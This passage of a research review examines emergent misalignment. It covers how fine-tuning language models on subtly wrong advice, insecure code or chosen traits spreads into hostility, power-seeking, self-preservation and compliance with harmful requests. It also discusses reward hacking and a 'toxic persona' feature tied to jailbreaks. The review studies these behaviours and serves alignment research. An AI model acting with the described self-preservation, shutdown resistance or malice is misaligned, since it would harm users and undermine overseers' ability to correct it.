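These results show that a model can become hostile without copying hostile wording, or any wording at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had a representation of a bad character, because a reward was enough to make it hostile.

The reward might still have favoured malice indirectly. A grader that scores answers for inaccuracy may give its highest scores to the most outrageous medical advice, which is often the most dangerous. Over thousands of answers, that could favour recklessness as well as error. Giving the same reward for any false statement, however harmless, would help separate recklessness from error.

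The reward-hacking o3-mini model, which learned to cheat on coding tests, was also trained with RL, but it scored 0% on the same 44 questions, so RL that rewards bad work is not enough to make a model hostile. Cheating produces code that seems to satisfy the user's tests, while wrong advice can hurt the user directly, and perhaps only wrong advice suggests that the assistant means harm. However, the two experiments used different tasks, so other differences could explain the result.

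### How much wrong data it takes

A company's training data usually contains some errors, so Wang and colleagues tested how many it takes to make a model misaligned. They kept the dataset at 6,000 answers and varied the share that was wrong. GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of the health answers in its training data were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up three quarters of the data to produce even mild misalignment. Both thresholds are approximate because they tested only some mixtures.

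Comparing these mixtures with other experiments suggests that the share of bad answers matters more than the number.

| Model | Bad answers in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% of 6,000 (300), code or health | No misalignment, but an internal warning signal rose |
| GPT-4o | 25% of 6,000 (1,500), health | Misaligned |
| GPT-4o | 75% of 6,000 (4,500), code | Mildly misaligned |
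| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 50%, mixed with ordinary chat | Negligible misalignment in five of six models |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100% of about 300, careers | About as misaligned as with all 5,900 |

The last row comes from Paulo and colleagues, who found that training OLMo on only a random 5% of the bad answers, about 300, made it badly misaligned. Training on 1% was not enough. In contrast, about 300 bad answers mixed with 5,700 good ones left GPT-4o with a score of 0%, though the comparison isn't exact because the models differ.

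*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half bad medical, financial or sports advice and half chat. Only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, at 18%. For the other five, chat data that showed an assistant behaving normally was enough to prevent clear misalignment, and it didn't have to correct the bad advice.

Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this. In an invented example from the persona selection model, the helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure answer therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and each secure answer roughly halves them. It takes between five and six secure answers to cancel one insecure answer, so in a long dataset the malicious character ends up more likely than the helpful one only if more than about 15% of the answers are insecure. The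 15% figure depends on made-up probabilities, but the example shows why there should be a threshold and why it should vary with the kind of error. Subtly wrong health advice may be stronger evidence of malice than insecure code, which ordinary programmers write by accident.

The warning signal in the first row is the toxic persona feature. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad, before any hostility appeared on the test, so it could be useful for checking training data. But a rise doesn't mean that hostility will follow, and in the cheating GPT-4o model it didn't. Cruder signals may not help. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size of the training updates and the direction they moved the model, and neither consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

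### Two models that stayed harmless

Su and colleagues got a different result when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on wrong answers from Wang and colleagues' data. Misalignment stayed close to zero in both models. Su and colleagues compared these answers with their evil character and conclude that a malicious character in the data drives emergent misalignment much more strongly than errors do.

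Both models seem susceptible to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues trained them on wrong advice from the same source and report that every model they tested became misaligned. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and 23 to 27% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Small size doesn't prevent the effect, since Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with only half a billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). Some small models respond weakly, and *Position* cites rates below 10% for several Llama and Gemma models trained on bad advice about extreme sports, but even that is a larger effect than Su and colleagues found.

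A lenient judge is also an unlikely explanation. Su and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge, and Paulo and colleagues found that its scores correlated at about 0.9 with those from their own judge.

The judge's scoring criteria may matter more. Su and colleagues had answers scored from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, using almost the same criteria as Wang and colleagues, under which merely wrong advice doesn't count. Vetter and colleagues used the looser standard from Betley and colleagues, which measures how well an answer aligns with human values, so a careless answer can score badly. Smaller models might therefore learn to give harmful advice on many subjects without expressing any wish to harm people. Golechha and colleagues used a strict rubric and found that insecure code had a small effect on Olmo-32B, which is consistent with this. Scoring one set of answers under both definitions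 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the criteria, without any new training.

A stricter definition can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o became clearly misaligned under Wang and colleagues' version of that definition. Su and colleagues also don't say whether they used the obvious or the subtle errors, and their test questions may have been further from the training data.

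They also trained for longer, going through the data three times in batches of two, which for 6,000 answers means about 9,000 updates to the model. Wang and colleagues went through it once in batches of 64, or about 94 updates. Perhaps the longer training taught the smaller models the wrong facts in detail instead of a general tendency, which would fit their lower scores on MMLU. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a test of 29 training schedules on one model and one domain. None of them produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

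The definition of misalignment seems the most promising of these explanations, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out the others. Two other teams found substantial misalignment in the same models or closely related ones, so Su and colleagues' result is weak evidence that wrong answers are harmless without a malicious character.

### Wrong answers written by people

Most of the data that has made models hostile was written by other models. Wang and colleagues also tried human mistakes, using 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. A third dataset had 1,876 general questions and answers with other faults, such as a reference to a graph the model couldn't see. Each dataset had a counterpart of good human-written data.

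Ordinary GPT-4o models trained on bad human-written answers showed almost no misalignment once the researchers excluded incoherent models, and the same was true of those trained on good ones. Before the exclusion, bad human data produced only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active either. Many of the misaligned answers came from models that had started to ramble. For example, one model trained on harmless Python functions gave sensible advice about keeping a neighbour off the lawn, then suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

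People's mistakes may be less damaging because they are honest. A student who gets an integral wrong is trying to get it right, whereas the synthetic advice is consistently wrong and often discourages the user from seeking help. On the associative account, only the synthetic advice suggests bad intent.

But this experiment is a weak test of that idea. The incoherence limit can stop training very early, possibly before a model has learned much from the errors. The general questions weren't chosen for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues say that clearly malicious human data might still produce emergent misalignment.

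The form of the data may matter as much as who wrote it. Vetter and colleagues had linked misaligned features to human-written web documents, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from the same content did. In those pairs the assistant itself delivers the bad content, whereas a web page about a villain is little evidence of what the assistant is like.

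Yet when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly rewrite human answers, the models trained on them became less misaligned and more coherent. So rewriting by a model doesn't always make data more dangerous. In that experiment it probably removed the unfamiliar style that was making GPT-4o incoherent, while Vetter and colleagues' rewriting turned stories into the assistant's own behaviour. Nobody seems to have run the most direct comparison, in which people and a model write equally harmful answers to the same questions in the same format. Such a control is needed because *An Emergent Mirage* found that apparently minor properties of the training text could change whether a model became misaligned.

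### Whether hallucination comes first

If training on wrong answers makes a model hostile, it might do so in stages, with the model first becoming careless about the truth and then about people. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for this order in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper that shares its main title with Betley and colleagues' work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,986 medical examples and 7,444 mathematical ones. Each dataset had a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version, which gave six training runs. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had GPT-4.1-mini score each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for evil.

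| | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Rises from step 2, peaks at about 95 | Rises above 60 |
| First sign of evil | Steps 14 to 16 | Steps 160 to 186 |
| Level of evil | 31 (mild data) and 47 (strong data) by step 20 | Stays below 0.75 |

In medicine, hallucination rose first and malice soon followed, while in mathematics only hallucination rose. Park and colleagues suggest watching for hallucination during fine-tuning as an early warning, and say that it appeared 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice. At two steps per checkpoint, that would be 36 to 44 steps, but the first signs of the two traits in the table are only 12 to 14 steps apart. Either the longer lead refers to some other milestone or one of the figures is wrong.

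The fact that hallucination rises before malice doesn't show that it causes malice. Wrong medical answers are full of invented facts, so hallucination is close to the target trait and should rise early in training. Malice is less similar to the training data and would probably take longer to appear even if neither trait influenced the other. Wang and colleagues saw a similar order when they varied the share of insecure code in the training data. As the share grew, the model began writing insecure code before its other behaviour got worse. Together with Li and colleagues' finding about distance, this suggests that training first and most strongly changes the behaviour most similar to the training data.

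A common cause could also produce the delay. If training gradually makes a bad character more likely, both traits might depend on that change. Hallucination would probably appear first, after a smaller change, since even harmless fine-tuning raised it in GPT-4o.

Park and colleagues propose that hallucination comes first because a model only has to revert to behavior from pretraining, while malice requires it to overcome its safety training. The claim about malice is doubtful, because training on wrong advice made GPT-4o about as misaligned when it had never learned to refuse harmful requests as when it had.

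The mathematics runs are the best evidence against a direct causal link from hallucination to malice, because hallucination rose greatly in them with almost no malice. In Su and colleagues' trigger experiment, the trigger that brought out hallucination also left evil low. Hallucination is therefore not enough to make a model malicious, though it might still contribute when the subject matter offers a chance to hurt someone.

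Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigidity of formal reasoning, which leaves little room for malice. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong mathematics made GPT-4o about as misaligned as training on wrong medical advice did. Their mathematical data included questions about the advantages of different methods, with confident, misleading answers in prose. Such answers are more like bad advice than faulty calculations are, which may explain the disagreement better than the subject does. The two studies also used different models, and Park and colleagues did only one run with each of their six datasets.

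Hallucination could be a useful early warning of malice without causing it, but it would have raised a false alarm in mathematics. To test whether hallucination contributes to malice, researchers would have to change it separately, for example by training on the same harmful medical advice while adding examples that keep the model accurate about other facts. If malice still rose at the same point in training, hallucination would not be a necessary step.

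## What changes when 24 traits are raised one at a time

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model on one fault and then tested it for a few others they already suspected. This method misses any link that nobody thought to test. Hunter and colleagues instead raised 24 traits one at a time, both harmless and harmful, and measured all 24 after each run. The result is a spillover matrix, with a row for each trait they raised and a column for each trait they measured. The diagonal shows how far each target trait moved, and the other cells show spillover.

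### The traits and the four ways of raising them

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Malevolent | Spitefulness, punitiveness, narcissism, power-seeking, acquiring resources, self-preservation, complying with harmful requests |
| Undesirable in other ways | Sycophancy, claiming superintelligence |
| Benign or neutral | Cooperation, agreeableness, honesty-humility, caring about the user, caring about animals, caring about aesthetics, rule-based ethics, utilitarian ethics, virtue ethics, neuroticism, risk-seeking, claiming sentience, certainty, weighing probabilities, sticking to procedures |

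A model scores high for complying with harmful requests if it gives practical help to someone who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group. Some traits in the last row are hardly virtues, but none is an obvious fault, as spite is.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger open model from Nvidia. Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in up to four ways:

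- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction telling the model to show the trait;
- eight example questions and answers placed in the prompt;
- SFT on 50 example answers, most of them originally written by Claude Sonnet 4.6;
- GRPO, with the judge model's score for the trait as the reward.

The first two methods involve no training.

The training was very light. The Qwen models made one pass through 50 examples, which takes about seven updates at eight examples per update. Nemotron made three passes because one had no measurable effect. GRPO ran for at most 15 steps. Effects that take longer to develop may therefore be missing from the matrix. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, for example, malice first appeared after 14 to 16 steps.

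Hunter and colleagues also switched off Qwen3.5-9B's written reasoning. Kaplan had found a far larger side effect in the same model with reasoning off than with it on, so Hunter and colleagues' figures may not apply to a model that reasons before it answers.

Not every method suited every model (a base model has no system prompt, for instance), which left ten combinations of model and method. Trying each combination on all 24 traits gave 240 runs. Hunter and colleagues excluded the 24 runs in which the target trait rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

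Ten of the failures were SFT runs. SFT failed to raise agreeableness, care for animals or care for the user in either Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron. Both models have already been trained to be considerate, so they may have had little room to improve. These failures leave gaps in the SFT matrix for some of the traits that would best show what training for kindness does.

### How far the other traits move

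In a typical run, the average off-target trait moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (the median ratio was 0.27). The ratio was similar for all four methods, ranging from 0.20 to 0.31. The other traits moved as far on average as the target in only three of 237 successful runs. That total includes 21 runs in which SFT lowered a trait instead of raising it.

The average ignores direction, so a rise of 0.3 and a fall of 0.3 both count as 0.3. Random error therefore adds to the average instead of cancelling out, and drift adds to it too. The target trait must have caused less than a quarter of the movement.

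Some individual effects are also larger than an average shows. Training on certainty (stating and defending positions with more confidence than the evidence supports) lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations across the three models. Perhaps the judge gave answers that don't hedge lower agreeableness scores because they sound curt.

Runs that raised the target trait more also tended to move the other traits more, with a correlation of 0.45. If one training method produces more spillover than another, the reason may simply be that it raised its target trait further.

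### What predicts spillover from fine-tuning

If spillover follows a pattern, some other measurement should predict it. Hunter and colleagues tried several and scored each by its Spearman correlation with the spillover from SFT. This correlation compares two rankings of the matrix's cells, one from the largest fall to the largest rise and the other in the order the measurement predicts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

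The last column of the table converts the numbers into estimates of how often each forecast would put two randomly chosen cells in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes the values roughly follow a bell curve.

| Forecast of SFT spillover | Correlation | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the same trait in the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
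| The average effect of training on all the other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| GRPO on the same trait in the same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best version | 0.35 | 62% |
| Training on no trait in particular | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | 58% |
| Spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 | 56% |

The best predictor of what SFT will do to one model is what it did to the others. This agreement between separate models suggests that spillover isn't mostly chance, even though Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once.

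The agreement may come from the shared training and testing setup rather than from anything inside the models. All three were trained on the same 50 answers for each trait, given the same test questions and scored by the same judge. Any other traits that came through in those answers would affect all three. Two of the models are also closely related, since Qwen3.5-9B was built from the base version.

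A separate experiment also suggests that many side effects of fine-tuning come from the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to find small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One consists of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They found 6,575 such sets by training a small Qwen model. When they trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the same sets, 72% produced the intended side effect in all five. The search kept only sets that had worked on the first model, so this figure doesn't measure how common side effects are in ordinary data.

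A fine-tuned model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its training answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers by three other models, none of which had been told to show any trait. Llama's traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was only 0.38, which was no better than chance. In the main experiment, some of the apparent spillover from a trait such as cooperation may therefore come from the models picking up Claude's habits.

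This could help explain why GRPO results predict SFT results only moderately well (0.42) within the same model, because under GRPO a model learns from its own answers and has no other writer to copy. Random error is unlikely to be the main reason, since each method's results predict that method's results in other models better (0.63 for GRPO and 0.71 for SFT).

Neither the strong persona account nor the separate dispositions account predicts this much dependence on the method. The weak persona account is more compatible with it. But Hunter and colleagues didn't match the two methods on how much they raised the target traits, so those amounts may also have differed.

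A system prompt predicts the effects of SFT fairly well, so a developer could use one as a quick check before training. Examples in the prompt predicted them well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in Qwen3.5-9B (0.16), where the examples also failed to raise the intended trait in six of 24 attempts. A base model readily continues whatever pattern is in its prompt, while a model trained as an assistant may keep behaving as usual despite eight examples of different behavior.

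### Whether spillover runs both ways

If training on trait A raised trait B whenever training on B raised A, safety researchers could train a model to be spiteful, see which harmless traits changed along with the spite, and learn which kinds of harmless training to be careful with.

Hunter and colleagues tested this by using the effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B. Raising a trait and lowering it may not have opposite effects, so when raising B had lowered A, they used a run that lowered B instead, if they had one. For SFT the forecast was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.18. For GRPO the correlation was 0.56, almost as high as when they used other models to make the forecast.

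Some of the one-way links make sense. Training on spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 standard deviations, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. But training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training on narcissism and on acquiring resources lowered it by 0.05 and 0.17. A floor effect can't explain this asymmetry, because a trait at the bottom of the scale can still rise. Similarly, training on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism barely changed honesty-humility.

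The weak persona account and the associative account predict this kind of asymmetry. Someone who acts out of spite will probably want to punish people, but many ambitious people aren't spiteful.

Drift can make a symmetrical link between two traits look lopsided. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits lowered care for the user by 0.99 on average and raised claims of sentience by 0.72. Even if these two traits had no link, training on sentience would lower care by about 0.99, and training on care would raise claims of sentience by about 0.72. The forecast doesn't correct for drift, so the underlying links could be more symmetrical than 0.18 suggests.

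GRPO may cause less drift because it trains a model on its own answers, although it favours unusual ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on harmless human-written answers with models fine-tuned on their own answers to the same questions, with five runs for each. The models trained on human-written answers became much more harmful, so the damage seems to come more from unfamiliar content than from the process of fine-tuning.

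The high symmetry under GRPO could also be an artifact of the judge, because GPT-5.6-luna both supplied the rewards and scored the results. If it scores grandiose language high on both narcissism and power-seeking, a model rewarded for either trait will learn to write grandiosely and score high on both. That would create a symmetrical link in every model without changing what the model is disposed to do. A second judge's scores agreed closely, so a quirk of one judge is a less likely cause, but both judges could be scoring tone rather than disposition.

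### Benign traits that raised harmful ones

Raising several harmless-sounding traits also raised worse ones. The changes below are in standard deviations, averaged over the three models after SFT, and every change was an increase in all three models.

| Trait they raised | Harmful trait that also rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 |
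| Risk-seeking | Complying with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

These are the largest effects among roughly a hundred pairs of a benign trait and a malevolent one, and the largest of many noisy results tend to be overestimates. The agreement among the three models makes this somewhat less likely, but repeating these few runs would be a much stronger check. Ye and colleagues found that some of their training sets no longer produced a side effect when they trained the same model on them again.

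Models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking too. This case is the easiest to understand, because a character that says it has feelings has something to lose from being switched off, and stories about such machines are often about that threat. Hunter and colleagues also mention earlier work by Chua and colleagues, who induced models to claim sentience and found that the models' other claims about themselves changed too.

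But self-preservation was also the harmful trait that benign training raised most often, which suggests a less specific cause. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study with human participants, where 67% of the 64 training sets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, although the search had targeted other behaviours for most of them. They think that the original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage. A model that stops saying it has no wishes of its own will score higher for self-preservation even if training hasn't strengthened any wish to survive.

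The rise in compliance with harmful requests after cooperation training is harder to explain. The training lowered agreeableness by 0.52 and care for the user by the same amount, so the model probably didn't just become more willing to do whatever the user asks, such as sabotaging a colleague. The examples may instead have treated cooperation as something people owe each other, with consequences for those who cheat. That would fit the rise in punitiveness, and helping someone retaliate counts as complying with a harmful request.

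Drift may account for much of the rise in compliance. Training on other traits raised compliance in Qwen3.5-9B by 0.56 on average, and if the other two models drifted as much, only about a third of the 0.84 rise would be specific to cooperation. But compliance also rose in the base model, which had no later safety training, so erosion of that training can't explain the rise there.

Training on a pleasant trait does not always weaken refusals. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused requests about as often as the originals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues' questions, by contrast, involve a particular target, so a change in how a model treats grievances might show up on one test and not the other.

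### A second matrix, built from characters

*Side Effects of Character Training* presents a smaller matrix for 11 characters, including loving, humorous, sarcastic and misaligned ones. It uses versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that Maiya and colleagues had already trained, each on a written description of one character. They used a form of DPO in which the chosen answers came from a stronger model playing the character and the rejected ones came from the original Qwen model.

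The scoring also differs from Hunter and colleagues'. The trained models, the original model and three leading commercial models answered moral dilemmas about AI. Models from the same group then judged which of two answers better fitted a given description. The results are on an Elo scale, like chess ratings. A gain of 140 points means a model's underlying score is about 2.2 times the original's.

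Training a model on one trait raised its score for that trait by 156 points on average. The most surprising side effect was that the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points for sarcasm.

Sarcasm is hard to score this way. A sarcastic model might respond to a proposal to deceive city officials with mock enthusiasm, and a judge that fails to detect the irony will score the response as support. When the researchers made the original model sarcastic with a system prompt, the judges identified the irony as a performance, and the link with misalignment disappeared. So either training produces nastier sarcasm than prompting does, or it produces drier sarcasm that the judges wrongly score as malice. The judges also included the misaligned model itself, whose verdicts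 may be unreliable.

The results for goodness have the same problem as the results for cooperation. Training on any of the ten other characters, even the loving one, lowered the model's goodness score. Training on goodness itself raised the score by only 15 points, probably because the original model was already close to the best it could do, and almost any change from there would lower the score. The experiment has no copy trained on neutral data, so it can't separate the effect of a loving character from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

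### What is left of a simple good-versus-bad account

If models had a single scale from good to bad, training on a good trait should reduce every bad trait. The results for cooperation, virtue ethics and the loving character all seem to contradict this. One possible explanation that keeps the single scale is that fine-tuning on any content also moves a well-behaved model toward the bad end, and that with only 50 examples this effect can outweigh the good trait's effect. This is plausible for Qwen3.5-9B but less so for the base model, which had no later training to move it toward the good end.

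Drift also doesn't explain why training on narcissism or power-seeking, both well towards the bad end, didn't bring out spite.

Good behaviour, it seems, can also spread. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader RL run, and the model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of other tests, including tests for reward hacking, deception and harmful advice. Some of the gains remained when OpenAI restricted the training to a single subject area and tested behaviour that seemed unrelated.

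The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's model was also learning from a wide range of ordinary data, which may have prevented the losses that a small training set causes on its own. OpenAI chose traits for being beneficial, whereas cooperation is good or bad depending on whom one cooperates with. It also used RL, while the rises in the table above all come from SFT. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and nobody outside the company has repeated the results. Training the three open models on cooperation again, with ordinary chat data mixed in, would show whether the mixture explains the difference.

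### Forecasts from human psychology and from models

If language models learned clusters of traits such as the Dark Tetrad from human writing, studies of human personality should predict spillover.

To find out, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to the closest concept in personality research and listed the known correlations for 27 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 then extended the list to the whole matrix. It described each trait by its loadings on six broad factors, such as empathy and rule-following, and calculated

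predicted spillover from A to B = 0.8 × cos(A, B) × r(A) × r(B).

Here cos(A, B) is the cosine similarity between the loadings of traits A and B, which is negative when the traits have opposing profiles. The reliability weights r(A) and r(B) shrink the forecast for traits with no good human counterpart, such as claiming sentience.

The forecast had a correlation of 0.32 with the spillover from SFT, rising to 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest evidence in people. Hunter and colleagues compare the 0.32 with the agreement among the three models, about 0.69, and conclude that human psychology accounts for roughly half of the predictable signal. That estimate is generous, because the share of variation a correlation accounts for is its square. The squares are about 10% and 48%, so the fraction is closer to a fifth.

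The forecast did best for spillover onto traits with obvious human versions, such as narcissism and power-seeking, and onto compliance with harmful requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. It failed for self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. It also predicted that cooperation training would make models kinder and less willing to help with harm, the opposite of what happened.

Claude Opus 5.5 also made forecasts after reading the test questions and the judge's instructions, but not the results. In most versions, it had to assume a particular theory, such as that training shifts a persona or that models learn mainly superficial style. In two versions, it could reason however it liked. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly improved on the forecasts made without one. The human psychology forecast was one of these versions, so its correlation of 0.32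 may come as much from Claude's general sense of which traits go together as from the personality research.

The three models did slightly worse when they predicted their own spillover, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.25. A different model made better forecasts, and Qwen3.5-9B did no better than its base version. These results don't suggest that the models had inside knowledge of how they would change, or that they did more than guess from the names and descriptions of the traits.

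All these forecasts did worse than the average effect of training on the other traits, which ignores which trait was the target. The comparison is a little unfair because that average uses results that Claude didn't have. Still, it shows that much of the matrix depends on which traits move easily.

People also find the task hard. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from the training sets and asked which of eight behaviours each set would bring out. Most sets bring out several, and any of them counted as correct, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Always answering "resisting shutdown" without looking at the data would be right about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. When only the behaviour that each set was designed to produce counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol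 scores 57% and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. The model evidently detects something specific in the data, but a good part of its 86% comes from naming a side effect that most of the sets share.

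## Whether one underlying dimension explains the pattern

In the 24-trait matrix, training on cooperation and virtue ethics raised some harmful traits, which counts against a single scale running from good to bad. But the matrix covers only the models' answers. The best evidence for a single dimension is one feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that tracks misalignment across many kinds of bad training data.

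### What a single dimension would require

Suppose that training on trait A moves a model a distance g(A) along one dimension, and that trait B changes by w(B) for each unit of distance. Then

spillover from A to B = g(A) × w(B).

For bad traits both numbers are positive, so training on any one of them raises all the others. For good behaviour g(A) is negative, so training on it lowers all the bad traits. The formula also fixes the ratios between changes in off-target traits. If training on flattery raises spite by 0.2 and deception by 0.4, then any other training that raises spite by 0.3 must raise deception by 0.6. These ratios don't apply to the target trait, because training also raises it directly.

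An experiment that measures only a few traits can't test whether one underlying dimension explains the pattern. The table shows invented spillover values for two models. In the model with a shared shift, training on any trait raises the other three by 0.4. In the model with two clusters, flattery and boasting raise each other, spite and vengefulness raise each other, and neither pair affects the other.

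| Model | Trained on | Flattery | Boasting | Spite | Vengefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | Flattery | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared shift | Boasting | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared shift | Spite | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Shared shift | Vengefulness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Two clusters | Flattery | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters | Boasting | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters | Spite | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
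| Two clusters | Vengefulness | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Researchers who trained and measured only flattery and boasting would get the same four numbers from both models. They might conclude that bad traits rise together, which would be wrong for the model with two clusters. They would see the difference if they also measured spite.

Even the full matrix for the shared shift is ambiguous, because the 0.4 could be drift that fine-tuning on any data would cause. Training on neutral data would help distinguish the two explanations, since drift would still raise all four traits and a good-to-bad dimension would not. Training on kindness would also help, because it would lower the four traits if they lie on a good-to-bad dimension, whereas drift would raise them.

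### A feature that tracks misalignment

As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. The individual numbers rarely correspond to recognizable concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rewrite such a list, h, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

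Each direction d is a feature, and its weight a is how active the feature is. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 can be active at a time. This limit encourages it to learn features that each represent something specific. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, reasoning that the concepts that matter for generalization form during pretraining.

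They then looked for features that could explain the misalignment by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

1. They ran both versions on the 44 test questions and recorded each feature's average activity.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models. Eight of these had trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.
3. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activity, a technique called steering, and noted which ones made it misaligned.
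4. For the 40 most effective, they found the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

The toxic persona feature was the most effective of the ten, although nine other features had risen more after fine-tuning. Subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. It is also very active on prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions (jailbreaks), especially those that assign the model an unruly personality.

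Across the advice and code datasets, the feature rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Wang and colleagues had used many of the same models to find the feature, which makes this result less impressive. The feature also rose in the cheating GPT-4o, which scored 0%.

Another test helps explain why so many kinds of bad data strengthen the same feature. Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original model, without any fine-tuning, and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. So strengthening this feature is an easy way for a model to fit wrong advice, whether the subject is law or car maintenance.

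OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on bad legal advice. If the feature were the whole dimension, subtracting enough of it should fix both models. However, subtracting too much makes a model incoherent, and the researchers may have reached that limit before the legal-advice model recovered.

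### Whether good data reverses the change

If there is only one dimension, good examples from any domain should reduce bad behaviour in all of them. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost removed the misalignment in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also tried correct health advice, which is unrelated to code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

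This fits a single dimension well, though the health advice resembled the test more than it resembled the code, because ten of the 44 questions are about health. Results were more mixed on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour declined but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another domain mainly suppresses the broader misbehaviour, while training on the same domain does more to reverse the original fine-tuning.

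*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares how misalignment and re-alignment spread. Misalignment spread most to tasks that matched the training. Models trained on bad tutoring, for example, misbehaved much more on tutoring questions than models trained on bad critiques did, regardless of the subject. But re-alignment spread broadly across tasks. If the two were opposite movements along one dimension, they should spread in similar ways.

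Re-alignment may also be less complete than the usual tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction but still very low.

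Mixing the chat and the insecure code into one dataset made the gap much larger. With 20% insecure code, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the formatting instruction. A single fixed position on a good-to-bad scale can't explain this difference. The instruction itself could move the model along the scale, but then the position describes how the model behaves in one context, and a test in another context may reveal little about it.

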